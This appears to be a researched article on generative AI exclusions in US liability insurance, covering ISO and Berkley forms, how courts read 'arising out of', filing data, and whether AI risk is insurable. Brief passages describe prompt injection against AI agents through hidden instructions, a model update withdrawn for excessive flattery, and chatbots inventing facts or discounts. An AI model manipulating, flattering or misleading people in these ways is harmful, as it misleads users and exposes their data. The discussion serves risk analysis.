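# Generative AI exclusions in liability insurance: do they show that AI risk is uninsurable?

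## What liability policies cover and what the AI exclusions remove

Generative AI exclusions are clauses that remove losses connected with generative AI (software that produces text, images or code on request) from a company's liability insurance, which pays when someone sues the company. US insurers began writing them in 2024 and 2025. The best known are an "absolute" AI exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley and three optional forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO). ISO, a part of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard wording most American insurers build on. Insurers have been able to use its AI forms since January 2026.

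Whether AI exclusions show that AI risk is uninsurable depends first on what they remove. A risk is uninsurable if no private insurer can cover it at a price that both insurer and buyer accept. Some observers conclude that AI risk meets this definition because insurers, whose business is pricing risk, decline to cover it. But the exclusions differ greatly, and a policy that excludes a claim may never have covered it, or another policy may still cover it.

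### How the policies divide up claims

A US business usually buys several liability policies, each for a different kind of claim. The basic one is the commercial general liability (CGL) policy. Its Coverage A pays for bodily injury and property damage, and its Coverage B pays for "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, invasion of privacy and the misappropriation of advertising ideas, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM.

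A CGL policy generally does not pay for purely financial loss. Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions, covers losses that faulty services or advice cause to clients. If an accountant's software misstates a client's tax bill, for example, the client's claim belongs under the accountant's professional liability policy because nobody is hurt and no property is damaged. Employment practices liability insurance covers claims by workers and job applicants, for instance over discrimination. Directors' and officers' (D&O) liability insurance covers claims over how a company's leaders managed it or what they told investors.

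The legal nature of the claim, rather than the technology behind it, usually decides which policy applies. The law firm Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* notes that one AI system can therefore produce claims under several policies, depending on how the plaintiffs frame their complaint.

An endorsement is a form that an insurer attaches to a policy to change its terms. The Insurance Services Office (ISO) endorsement CG 40 48, *Exclusion* (2025), fits on one page. It adds one exclusion and one definition and leaves the rest of the policy unchanged.

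Before such endorsements appeared, ordinary policies did not mention AI, and insurers paid for AI losses because nothing in the wording let them refuse. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI", according to Lyons (2026) in *Arising Out of AI?*. Levine, Pappas and Zullo (2025), writing from the policyholder's side in *AI Risk*, doubt that it was ever mysterious, because they regard AI as one more cause of loss. They cite a lawsuit against Character Technologies alleging that its chatbot raised the risk of suicide and self-harm among young users. They see it as an ordinary defective-product case in which the product happens to be AI.

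The insurance reference service PropertyCasualty360 (2025) describes the ISO exclusions as clarifying that CGL policies never contemplated generative AI, but it also concludes that attaching one will generally reduce coverage, since nothing excluded the losses before. These positions are in tension, and policyholders can use the second. Courts sometimes treat a new exclusion as evidence that the older wording was broader, according to Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, and many companies hold older "occurrence-based" policies that may still apply to suits brought today. An exclusion added in 2026 does not change a 2023 policy, though it may help the policyholder argue that the older policy covers AI.

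### The three ISO forms

CG 40 47, the widest of the three, adds exclusions to both Coverage A and Coverage B, so the policy no longer covers bodily injury, property damage or personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. CG 40 48 changes only Coverage B, so a company with this form loses cover for an AI-written libel but keeps it for bodily injury caused by AI.

The third form, CG 35 08 (Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025)), attaches to a separate coverage part for products and completed operations, meaning goods a business has sold and work it has finished. It removes that part's coverage for bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI. These three forms are among six on generative AI that ISO published in July 2025, according to Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*.

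All three exclusions define generative AI as any machine-learning system that has learned from data and can produce "content or responses", including but not limited to text, images, audio, video and code. Verisk took the definition from government sources and from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the state regulators' body, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

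The word "responses" is ambiguous. A program that scores loan applications doesn't create content in the ordinary sense, as a chatbot plainly does, but an insurer could argue that a score is a response. Independent Agent distinguishes AI that processes data and makes decisions from AI that creates something new, as most people would. If a court took "responses" to mean any output, that distinction would disappear, and the word "generative" in the form's title would have no effect.

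The forms also exclude injury arising out of generative AI without specifying whose AI it must be or mentioning the policyholder's use of it. Lathrop GPM concludes that the exclusions apply equally to tools from outside vendors and tools built in-house, and that incidental use may be enough to trigger them.

### Berkley's form PC 51380

Berkley's exclusion applies to different policies. Form PC 51380, dated June 2024, amends directors' and officers', employment practices, and fiduciary liability cover (the last protects the people who run a company's benefit plans). Much of the trade press gets this list wrong. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) lists errors and omissions instead of employment practices, and so does the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth in the National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*,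 which reprints the operative text. Lathrop GPM has the right list. The error matters because it hides the form's effect on hiring claims and wrongly suggests that the form affects claims over bad professional advice.

The form removes payment for any claim "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" any of four things.

1. **Use of AI.** The first clause covers any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity". Its examples include content that someone made or spread with AI, products and services that incorporate AI, missing or deficient AI policies and training, and promises that a customer-service chatbot made. One example is a company's failure to recognise content that a third party created with AI. If a finance chief wires money to a fraudster who has faked the chief executive's voice, and shareholders sue the board over it, the clause applies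 even though the company itself used no AI.
2. **Statements about AI.** The second clause covers what the company discloses about its own use of AI, about its AI plans, and about threats that AI poses to its business. A publisher that tells investors it has nothing to fear from chatbots, and turns out to be mistaken, would fall under it.
3. **Breaches of AI law.** The third clause covers alleged violations of any law, from local to international, that regulates AI or disclosures about AI. A general anti-discrimination statute is probably not such a law, though the first clause may catch the same claim.
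4. **Demands to respond to AI risk.** The fourth clause covers any demand, request, order or legal requirement that the company investigate, monitor or address the risks of AI. A regulator's letter would qualify, and so, on the wording, would a shareholder's.

Berkley's definition of AI is much wider than ISO's. It includes any "machine-based system" that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions, so generative systems are only one of the kinds included. Policyholder Pulse warns that, read literally, the definition could reach machine assistance that companies had relied on for years before the generative AI boom. Hunton's lawyers add that the brokers, risk managers, claims handlers and judges who will have to apply the definition are not AI engineers and will disagree about what falls inside it. That worry is fair for a pricing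 spreadsheet with some statistics in it, but weak for a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants, because both fit the definition on any reading.

Insurers call an exclusion "absolute" when it reaches even claims only remotely connected to the excluded thing. Fisher (2019), in *Beware of "Absolute" Insurance Policy Wording*, gives the example of an insurance broker who sells an engineer a policy that fails to cover a pollution claim. The engineer sues the broker for bad advice. If the broker's own policy has an absolute pollution exclusion, the broker's insurer can refuse to pay because the claim involves pollution, even though the broker polluted nothing. Fisher recommends limiting the exclusion to acts of the insured, whereas Berkley's AI exclusion applies to acts "by any person or entity".

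### Four claims under both wordings

Take four lawsuits against a manufacturer that holds all the usual policies.

| Claim | Policy that would normally pay | ISO forms | Berkley's PC 51380 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival sues over a defamatory advertisement that AI wrote | CGL, Coverage B | CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 removes the cover | Clause 1 applies, to little effect |
| A customer's technician sues over an injury traced to AI-drafted maintenance instructions | CGL, Coverage A, or a separate products policy | CG 40 47 or CG 35 08 removes the cover | Clause 1 applies, to little effect |
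| Rejected applicants sue over bias in a non-generative hiring tool | Employment practices | No effect | Clause 1 removes the cover |
| Shareholders sue over statements about AI | D&O | No effect | Clause 2 removes the cover |

The advertisement is the easiest case for an insurer to exclude, because the model generated the harmful words. Berkley's form adds little here, since directors and officers (D&O) policies tend not to cover defamation anyway. Fisher quotes another Berkley D&O form that already excludes libel, slander, disparaging publications and bodily injury.

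For the maintenance instructions, coverage depends on who was hurt. Workers' compensation insurance would normally cover an injury to the manufacturer's own employee, so nearly every other liability policy excludes it. That exclusion normally wouldn't apply to a customer's technician. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, reports a similar scenario from a white paper by the law firm Reed Smith and a vendor of AI safety software, in which an AI system helps investigate workplace accidents, its output contributes to a later injury, and the insurer may deny the claim under CG 40 47.

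The hiring case resembles a real one, *Mobley v. Workday*, which a job applicant filed in 2023. The plaintiff alleges that Workday's screening software filtered out applicants who were African-American, disabled or over 40. Levine and colleagues place such a suit under employment practices insurance, and Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* says D&O cover may apply too. The ISO forms do not apply, because they amend a different policy and because a tool that only ranks people is hard to call generative. Berkley's definition is broader and counts a recommendation as an output.

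Shareholder suits alleging that a company oversold its AI are common enough to have a nickname, "AI washing". In the suit against Telus International, which Levine and colleagues describe, investors instead allege that the company failed to warn them that its AI offerings would take business from more profitable products. The exclusion in the second clause of PC 51380 applies to both kinds of suit.

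So the two wordings hardly overlap. A manufacturer would have to accept both before it lost cover for all four claims, and neither amends professional liability, where a client's purely financial loss from bad AI-assisted advice would land. (Fenwick reports that some insurers are adding separate exclusions to technology firms' errors and omissions policies.)

### How courts read "arising out of"

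In most injury suits, a defendant pays only if its conduct was the "proximate cause" of the harm, meaning a cause close enough for the law to assign blame. When an insurance policy says "arising out of", most US courts require only some causal connection, short of proximate cause, according to a survey of cases by the insurance publisher IRMI. Florida's supreme court has read the phrase as broadly as "having a connection with". New York courts apply a "but for" test to exclusions, under which the insurer owes no defence if none of the plaintiff's claims could exist without the excluded activity.

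Asbestos exclusions are a close parallel to the AI forms. General Refractories made heat-resistant products, some containing asbestos, and faced about 31,440 lawsuits. Two of its policies from the 1980s excluded losses "arising out of asbestos". The company argued that "asbestos" meant the raw mineral, which it had never mined or sold, and a trial court agreed and ordered the insurer Travelers to pay $21 million plus interest. On appeal, the federal judge Vanaskie (2017), in *General Refractories Company v. First State Insurance Co*, reversed the award because "arising out of" requires only but-for causation under Pennsylvania law. Without raw asbestos there would have been no asbestos products and no injuries, so the exclusion applied even if "asbestos" meant only the raw mineral.

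That reasoning largely carries over to AI if a generative model sits anywhere in the chain of events. A manufacturer could not escape the exclusion by saying that the technician relied on a printed manual and never on an AI. Crawford (2026), in *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies*, applies the broad reading to the ISO forms and warns that a tangential link to AI may be enough. But the asbestos ruling worked because even the narrowest meaning of the word led to the same result. Under the narrow meaning of "generative AI", a hiring tool or a credit score involves no generative AI, so the outcome depends on which definition applies.

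A but-for test can also help the policyholder. Suppose an engineer wrote the wrong pressure limit into the maintenance instructions and a chatbot only tidied the grammar. The technician would have been hurt without the chatbot, so the injury does not arise out of AI under this test, though a Florida court might still find a "connection". Vanaskie notes that in Pennsylvania the insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies. This could be hard with AI, because the insurer may have to work out whether a person or an AI wrote a particular line of a document years earlier.

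Courts in some states are less generous to insurers. Indiana courts look for the "efficient and predominating cause", which in the example might well be the engineer's error or a supervisor's failure to check the draft. Tennessee courts uphold cover if a cause that the policy does not exclude was a substantial factor. Montana's supreme court read "arising out of" broadly in a clause that granted cover and then, within a year, narrowly in one that took cover away, because it held that the phrase is ambiguous and doubts should favour the insured. California's courts disagree about exclusions that use the phrase (Nesbitt, 2016, *Court split 'arising out of' insurance policy exclusions*). The same ISO sentence could therefore remove cover for a claim in Pennsylvania but not in Indiana.

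No court appears to have ruled on an AI exclusion as of early December 2026. Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM, told Insurance Journal in July that there was no leading case yet, and expected the first disputes to involve directors and officers (D&O) policies and errors and omissions policies. SDV Law's *Beyond Privacy and Regulation* lists the breadth of the generative AI exclusion among the questions courts have yet to face.

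A Delaware judge held that Meta's insurers need not defend it against thousands of suits over harm to children, because the suits alleged deliberate conduct and CGL policies cover accidents, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Loses Insurance for Defense in Major Social Media Addiction Litigation* (2026). This limit predates AI exclusions, and an AI developer could lose its cover the same way under a policy without one.

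### Could an exclusion empty the policy?

Policyholder lawyers can also point out that courts often refuse to read an exclusion so broadly that it "swallows" the cover the policy promised. Policyholder Pulse applies this to AI, arguing that once a company uses AI in marketing, customer service, logistics and hiring, almost any claim against it will have some link to AI, so an absolute exclusion would leave little covered. A more modest argument is that when a lawsuit mixes AI allegations with others, an insurer that might owe cover for any one of them must generally defend the whole suit. Judges also still read exclusions narrowly. In February 2026, Mondaq reports, a federal court in Massachusetts found that no reasonable policyholder would read the exclusion at issue as applying to a copyright claim, and ordered the insurer to provide a defence.

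The argument that the exclusion swallows the coverage looks strong for a company whose whole business is AI and whose D&O policy includes PC 51380. For most other companies it seems premature. A manufacturer with that form is still covered when shareholders allege ordinary accounting fraud, and one with CG 40 47 is still covered when a visitor slips on a wet floor. Fisher reports that courts in many states have found absolute wording clear and enforced it, even when the results were harsh. The argument should gain force as AI spreads into routine work, because the same wording will exclude more claims each year.

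Insurers answer that they can afford to sell the rest of the policy because the exclusions are broad. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal that a premium has to match the exposure the insurer takes on, and that without exclusions underwriters "might just walk away from the risk" altogether. An optional exclusion at least lets an insurer keep the customer and leave out the part it cannot yet price. The insurer can also restore some of that coverage, and Jones Day advises policyholders to negotiate exceptions for incidental use of AI.

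Lyons gives a good example of what worries underwriters. A badly calibrated AI vision system on a production line passes an entire defective run before anyone notices, which leads to thousands of identical claims, and insurers have little loss history from which to set a price. But the example fits the ISO forms poorly, because a camera system that sorts good parts from bad creates no content. Unless "responses" is read to include a pass or a fail, CG 40 47 would leave those claims insured.

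## What insurers filed, adopted and said

An exclusion has no effect until an insurer attaches it to a policy. In the regulated part of the American market, this usually takes two steps. The insurer first submits the form in a public filing to the regulator in each state where it wants to use it. Later, when a customer's policy comes up for renewal, an underwriter decides whether to add the exclusion. Those decisions mostly leave no public record, so nearly every published figure about AI exclusions is a count of filings.

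### The filings

Berkley's form is dated June 2024. Insurers began filing ISO's forms in August 2025, a month after ISO published them, according to Rosanes. On 23 November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Insurers could use ISO's forms from 1 January 2026, and monthly filings peaked at 413 in February. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed AI exclusions in 2026.

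The most detailed count comes from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace for contractors. It reviewed state filings up to 31 July 2026 and found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions, up from none in mid-2025. The records came from the District of Columbia and every state except Minnesota, and 2,369 of the exclusions were already in force. Trades Coverage sells insurance, so it gains if contractors worry about gaps in their cover, but other firms collect the same filings and could correct an error.

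Each record is a form that an insurer has filed in one state. An insurer that files one exclusion in 50 jurisdictions creates 50 records, even if it hasn't yet added the exclusion to any policy. "In force" means only that the insurer may now use the form. The total averages about 82 records per jurisdiction, spread over several lines of insurance. In September the trade site Insurance Business reported in a headline that ISO's exclusion was "already on thousands of CGL policies", and in the article Rosanes cites the 2,369 records. A count of filings doesn't show how many policies carry the exclusion, though the headline may well be true, since one large insurer could add the form to thousands of customers' policies in a month.

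The count also misses some exclusions. It covers only "admitted" insurers, which file their forms with state regulators, and leaves out non-admitted insurers, which often take on unusual or hard-to-place risks. Fenwick adds that insurers may be reducing cover quietly, by revising their basic policy forms and narrowing definitions, and a search for AI exclusions would not find those changes.

Insuraviews, a company that tracks insurance filings, analysed more than 40,000 forms of all kinds that insurers submitted between 1 January and 21 April 2026. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the independent agents' association Big “I”, reports that seven insurers accounted for over 60% of the generative AI filings, and Liberty Mutual and AXA alone for almost 28%. Insuraviews' presenters attributed the pattern more to ISO's influence and coordinated drafting than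 to independent innovation. The thousands of records therefore largely reflect a few big groups filing much the same sentence in state after state, rather than thousands of separate judgments about AI.

About 40% of the AI exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay only after a claim has used up the limit of the policy underneath. Insurers would start with these policies if they worried more about very large losses than everyday ones. But the presenters expect the exclusions to spread to primary policies.

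### What regulators approved

The widely repeated figure that state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI comes from The Information's *Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb Win Approval to Drop AI Insurance Coverage* (23 April 2026). According to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, the figure describes requests by Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers concerning general liability policies, and Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most. CSIS applies the figure to subsidiaries of large insurers in one place and to insurers in general in another, and the narrower claim is safer.

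Insuraviews' presenters gave a much lower approval rate, a little over 41%, with outright disapprovals below 1%. The two sources probably disagree less than it seems. By these figures, more than half of the filings had no final decision on record, presumably because many were still pending in April, and regulators had approved at least 97% of the filings they had decided.

When regulators did object, they cited overly broad wording, missing or inadequate definitions of generative AI, language that removed the insurer's duty to defend, and conflicts with new state AI laws. These objections concern drafting and legality, and a decision to approve or reject a form is not a finding on whether AI risk is insurable. Approval can also involve little scrutiny, because in some states a form counts as approved if the regulator doesn't reject it within a set time.

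### How many insurers use the exclusions

ISO's forms are optional, and insurers often file forms they have no immediate plan to use. Big “I” calls such a form a "back-pocket tool". The insurer secures the right to use it, starts the regulator's review early, and may then add it only to the policies of customers it considers high-risk.

AIG is the clearest example of the gap between filing an exclusion and adopting it. It told the Illinois regulator that generative AI was a "wide-ranging technology" and that events leading to claims would probably become more common. But it told the Financial Times that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions at the time, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks*. The filing alone would have made AIG look like one of the insurers leaving the market.

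There is little evidence of actual use, and most of it comes from brokers. In April 2026 John Farley of the broker Gallagher said that "a few carriers" were starting to adopt the ISO exclusions (Lerner, *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge*, Business Insurance). Greg Eskins of the broker Marsh called the market restrained, and Kara Higginbotham of Zurich North America said that most policies needed no new AI wording and that many insurers were still weighing broad changes. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* describes CG 40 47 as beginning to appear on CGL policies. Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that commercial insurers have moved from discussing exclusions to implementing them. But in September Rosanes (2026) reported in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that most insurers' policies were still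 silent on AI and that the market had no clear standard.

Joe Lam, Verisk's vice president of liability, told Claims Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting the forms. He also said that any new ISO form attracts a lot of interest, whether it adds or removes cover. Alana McMullin of Lathrop GPM expected rapid adoption, but thought its extent would stay unknown until renewals came in. Business liability policies usually run for a year, so by the end of December 2026 most will have come up for renewal since the ISO forms took effect. Nobody appears to have published a count of how many policies now include one of the forms.

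### The reasons insurers gave

Insurers' most basic complaint is that their existing policies cover AI risks they didn't charge for. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re wrote in February 2026, in a passage that CSIS quotes, that general liability insurers do not model, underwrite or price AI risks. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) likewise describe exclusions in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* as a correction for unpriced exposure in existing policies. They also argue that insurers could offer businesses AI cover with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030 if the industry coordinates. The group includes people from insurers, brokers and AI companies, and Trout works for a firm that underwrites AI risk, so several of them would profit from a market in separate AI cover. Unpriced exposure is a reason to exclude AI from an existing policy, but it doesn't show that insurers who tried to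 price AI risk would fail.

A more serious reason is that insurers cannot see how the systems work. Mosaic, which sells specialist cover for AI-enhanced software, told the Financial Times that the outputs of large language models (the systems behind chatbots) are too unpredictable for traditional underwriting. It called the models "a black box" and declined to insure risks from systems such as ChatGPT, according to *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge* (Tom's Hardware).

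The usual figures for generative AI lawsuits in the US come from a Gallagher study, which reported a 978% increase between 2021 and 2025 and a 137% increase from 2024 to 2025. The study used data from Testudo, which sells insurance against harm from companies' generative AI, according to S&P Global. The 978% increase is measured from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, when there could not have been many such suits. CSIS also describes the count as cumulative, which means it can only go up. Wolfe Research, whose estimate CSIS also cites, put consumer AI suits against US businesses at about 800 in 2025, up 140% in a year. That estimate supports the claim of fast recent growth and gives a better sense of scale.

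Lawsuits can increase without adding to losses under the policies that insurers are amending. In the Gallagher study, patent claims made up 11.9% of cases and copyright claims 11.2%. Only specialist intellectual property policies cover patent infringement, according to CSIS, so an AI exclusion on a CGL policy saves the insurer nothing on those suits. The study's "personal injury" category, at 10.2%, refers to privacy violations and misuse of personal data, not bodily injury. Some of those claims could fall under Coverage B.

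Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, said in October 2026 that there had been "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). But Testudo's chief executive told S&P Global that traditional insurers were already paying AI claims under policies that don't mention AI. Both companies have a commercial interest here, since Marsh's clients want broad policies and Testudo's product is worth more if ordinary policies exclude AI. Neither executive gave a total, and both could be right if there have been few claims so far.

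Finally, insurers fear that one failure will produce claims from many customers at once. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 1,000 or 10,000 linked losses from one AI provider's mistake. This reason bears most directly on insurability, because pooling customers gives little protection when they all suffer losses at the same time.

### Two cases and a feared third

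Reports on the filings repeatedly cited two disputes. In one, the solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google for at least $110 million, alleging that Google's AI-written search summaries had spread false statements about it. In the other, a Canadian tribunal required Air Canada to honor a discount that its customer-service chatbot had invented, which cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars.

Neither is the kind of loss Kalinich described. Wolf River's claim is large, but it is against one very rich company, and even if Google lost in full, it would owe roughly a quarter of the loss he thought insurers could absorb. A similar suit against an ordinary business is the kind of claim that CG 40 47 and CG 40 48 exclude. Air Canada's loss is tiny, and because it is purely financial, a CGL policy would generally not have paid it even without an AI exclusion. Such a loss would matter to insurers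 if the same chatbot made the same promise to thousands of passengers, or if hundreds of companies ran a chatbot with the same fault.

The cases do show how hard it is to estimate the average claim. CSIS compares the Air Canada loss with the $1.5 billion that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to pay to settle a copyright suit, and concludes that a premium for such a range is a guess. That is a good reason for caution, but the comparison groups an airline's refund with an AI developer's copyright settlement, and a sensible insurer would charge the two companies different premiums.

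### Refusing a risk and refusing to include it

CSIS reads the filings as a retreat, arguing that a growing number of insurers are securing the right to refuse AI cover at any price. It warns that the next round of renewals could make exclusions the norm. Lam argues that underwriters would turn customers away if they couldn't exclude AI. On that account, the exclusions are nearly the reverse of a retreat, because an insurer that attaches CG 40 47 still covers the customer's other liabilities. But Lam's employer publishes the forms, and nobody has shown that insurers using them accept more AI-heavy businesses than insurers that don't. Even if they do, that would show only that those businesses' other risks are insurable.

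How insurers respond when a customer objects to an exclusion is better evidence. An insurer that thought AI losses were uninsurable would not restore the cover in exchange for a higher premium or better controls. The law firm Haynes Boone tells policyholders in *AI Exclusions Are Here, but Negotiable* (2026) that an underwriter's AI exclusion may be negotiable. McMullin expects some insurers to charge extra for the risk rather than exclude it, partly because broad exclusions make a policy harder to sell. Insuraviews' presenters predict that some policies will have blanket exclusions, while others will restore cover for customers who disclose their AI use and allow audits of it.

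An insurance group can exclude AI risks from one policy and sell cover for some of them in another. AXA was one of the two largest filers of AI exclusions in early 2026, but its subsidiary Axa XL sells an addition to its cyber policies for businesses building their own generative models. The addition covers certain losses, including those from tampered training data and from failure to obtain rights to copyrighted material.

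Mosaic's refusal to insure language models is harder to dismiss than an AI exclusion from AIG or Travelers. Those insurers can exclude AI from a general policy because customers don't buy the policy to cover AI, but Mosaic's business includes insuring AI-enhanced software.

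## Does AI liability meet the tests of an insurable risk?

Mosaic's complaint that language models are a black box concerns one condition of an insurable risk, that the insurer can estimate how often losses will happen and how large they will be. The insurance theorist Baruch Berliner published the classic list of such conditions in 1982. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) condenses it to six conditions.

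1. Losses happen by chance.
2. The insurer can estimate their odds and size.
3. Losses strike policyholders independently, so that a bad year for one offsets good years for others.
4. The largest possible loss has a limit.
5. Some premium is high enough for the insurer and low enough for the buyer.
6. The policyholder doesn't cause the loss on purpose, or grow careless because insurance will pay (a problem called moral hazard).

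AI losses differ widely on these tests. In Leung and colleagues' scoring, a chatbot's false statements meet all six conditions. Bias in a hiring tool counts as insurable if the employer has controls in place, though there are doubts about the odds of a loss, the independence of losses and the price of cover. Overselling a company's AI to investors fails because the company chooses to do it, and liability insurers have long refused to pay for deliberate deception.

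Data theft from an AI agent does not fit the first condition well. An agent that can read private data, take in text from strangers and send messages out can be manipulated by anyone who hides instructions in that text. The software developer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Whether a theft happens depends heavily on how the company set up the agent, so the sensible first step is to remove one of the three abilities, which an insurer could make a condition of cover.

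CSIS cites a harsher 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body, which found that generative AI fails three of Berliner's criteria and strains five more. (CSIS counts nine criteria in the original list, Leung and colleagues eight.) That assessment treats generative AI as one risk. Scoring each kind of loss separately seems more useful, since nobody buys insurance against a whole technology. But Leung and colleagues are too generous in places. They reason that false statements can be priced because several insurers quote for them, and that the losses are bounded because policies have limits. A policy limit would cap the insurer's payment even if the risk were uninsurable.

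### What correlation does to the price

Independence matters most for the price. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim, so it expects to pay $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, the total is rarely far from that. In any year, the insurer has a 0.5% chance of paying more than about $19 million (the one-in-200-year loss).

Now suppose that half the expected loss comes from an AI model that 500 of the clients share. Each year there is a 1% chance that the model fails and all 500 claim together. The expected loss is still $10 million a year, with $5 million from the shared failure and $5 million from unrelated claims. But the one-in-200-year loss rises to about $500 million, because it now includes the shared failure.

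Insurers must hold enough capital to survive a very bad year, and European rules require enough to cover a one-in-200-year loss. Investors expect a return on that capital, and policyholders pay for it through their premiums. The prices below are based on an assumed return of 8% a year and leave out running costs.

| | Expected yearly loss | One-in-200-year loss | Capital needed beyond the expected loss | Price per client |
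|---|---|---|---|---|
| All claims independent | $10 million | $19 million | $9 million | $10,700 |
| Half the risk from a shared failure | $10 million | about $500 million | about $490 million | about $49,000 |
| Shared failure excluded | $5 million | $12 million | $7 million | $5,600 |

Correlation more than quadruples the price, although average claims are the same. Few businesses would pay $49,000 a year to insure against a 1% chance of losing $1 million, so the lack of independence makes the risk fail the affordability test too.

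Insuring more clients wouldn't solve the problem. With 10,000 clients, the capital needed per client would fall from $9,000 to about $2,700 if claims were independent, but would stay near $490,000 if a shared failure still hit half of them.

Past claims would also mislead the insurer. There is a 90% chance that ten years pass without a shared failure. If that happens, the insurer would pay about $5 million a year in claims and conclude that its expected losses were half their true level.

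A large insurer would need less capital than the table shows, because the same money can cover both hurricanes and model failures, which rarely coincide. It could also exclude only the shared failure, which would make the remaining risk cheap to insure but leave clients to bear the shared failure themselves.

### Dependence on a few model providers

Leung and colleagues think dependence on a few model providers is the one new limit on insurability AI has created. A faulty update, a security hole or a regulator's order to withdraw a model can simultaneously affect every business that uses it. Hurricanes also cause correlated losses, but insurers can measure a storm's strength and know when it has struck, whereas there is no obvious scale for measuring a model failure. In their scoring, such losses aren't independent, the maximum loss keeps growing with the number of users, and a premium that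 covered the worst case would cost more than anyone would pay. They found no product that covers the combined losses.

According to Trout and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply over 80% of the foundation models (the general-purpose models beneath most AI products) that businesses use. In their example, a 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, and OpenAI withdrew it a week later. They also note that providers run several families of models with different faults, and that most application developers keep a rival's model as a backup. A backup helps in an outage, but it can't undo bad advice customers have already followed.

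Losses can also be correlated without any technical fault. RAND researchers Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson use the term "legal shock" for a ruling that makes a common AI practice grounds for suing many companies (reported in Hinton, 2026, *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*). For example, a judgment against one popular hiring tool could lead to lawsuits against every employer that used it.

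Insurers can only guess how much all this should add to premiums. No shared AI failure has yet caused losses large enough to force insurers and governments to respond together, and nobody knows whether the once-a-century figure in the example should be once a decade or once a millennium.

For now, Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures of the underlying model, which they say include hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). This exclusion is broader than necessary. Many hallucinations originate in the underlying model, so it could remove the cover that AI policies advertise most. Trout and colleagues concede that without good technical logs it is often impossible to tell a model's error from a customer's faulty setup. An exclusion limited to failures that affect many customers at once would address correlated losses and leave ordinary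 claims insured.

The size of the largest possible loss is a further problem for the companies that build the models. According to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, Anthropic warned in its filing for a stock market listing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI disasters costing less than about $50 billion and almost none above that. But a manufacturer that uses a chatbot to draft manuals has far less exposure than Anthropic, and the ISO and Berkley exclusions are aimed at ordinary businesses as much as at developers.

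### What insurers publicly claim to cover

Leung and colleagues mapped the market by listing 55 ways AI can cause a loss and checking each against 26 insurance products. The products were 14 AI policies and endorsements, six older types of policy such as cyber and D&O, and six exclusions or expected exclusions. Three people independently coded all 1,430 combinations from public material. Of the 461 combinations where an insurer had taken some visible position, 52.7% were affirmative, 27.5% silent and 19.7% excluded.

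These percentages count each product once, however many customers it has, so they don't measure market share. More than half the products on the list exist to cover AI. The researchers coded a loss as covered if a product page named it, even though the contract might attach conditions or exceptions, so they call their affirmative figures an upper bound. They coded the ISO forms as excluding only three of the 55 threats, compared with 39 for Berkley's PC 51380, but they accept that the ISO forms would exclude many more if a court read "arising out of" broadly.

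The available insurance also doesn't match the recorded harms. Leung and colleagues describe a companion study that compared the same threats with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents. Seven products covered "model drift", a model's gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change from those in its training data, but the study found no incidents of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent kind of recent incident. Insurers may prefer to cover drift because they can measure a system's accuracy and base a contract on that measurement.

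Despite these weaknesses, the study is good evidence that exclusions do not show AI risk to be uninsurable. Some insurers offer to cover many of the losses that others exclude. Leung and colleagues therefore call exclusion a market response rather than a finding on insurability, because an insurer can exclude a loss from an old policy form without believing that it is uninsurable.

### The AI policies on sale

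Munich Re has insured AI performance since 2018. Under its aiSure product, an AI vendor guarantees its customers a certain level of performance, and Munich Re backs the guarantee. This cover is much narrower than liability insurance, and Leung and colleagues coded it as covering 12 of the 55 threats. They also list Mosaic as a partner in the product, so Mosaic's refusal to insure language models does not extend to all AI.

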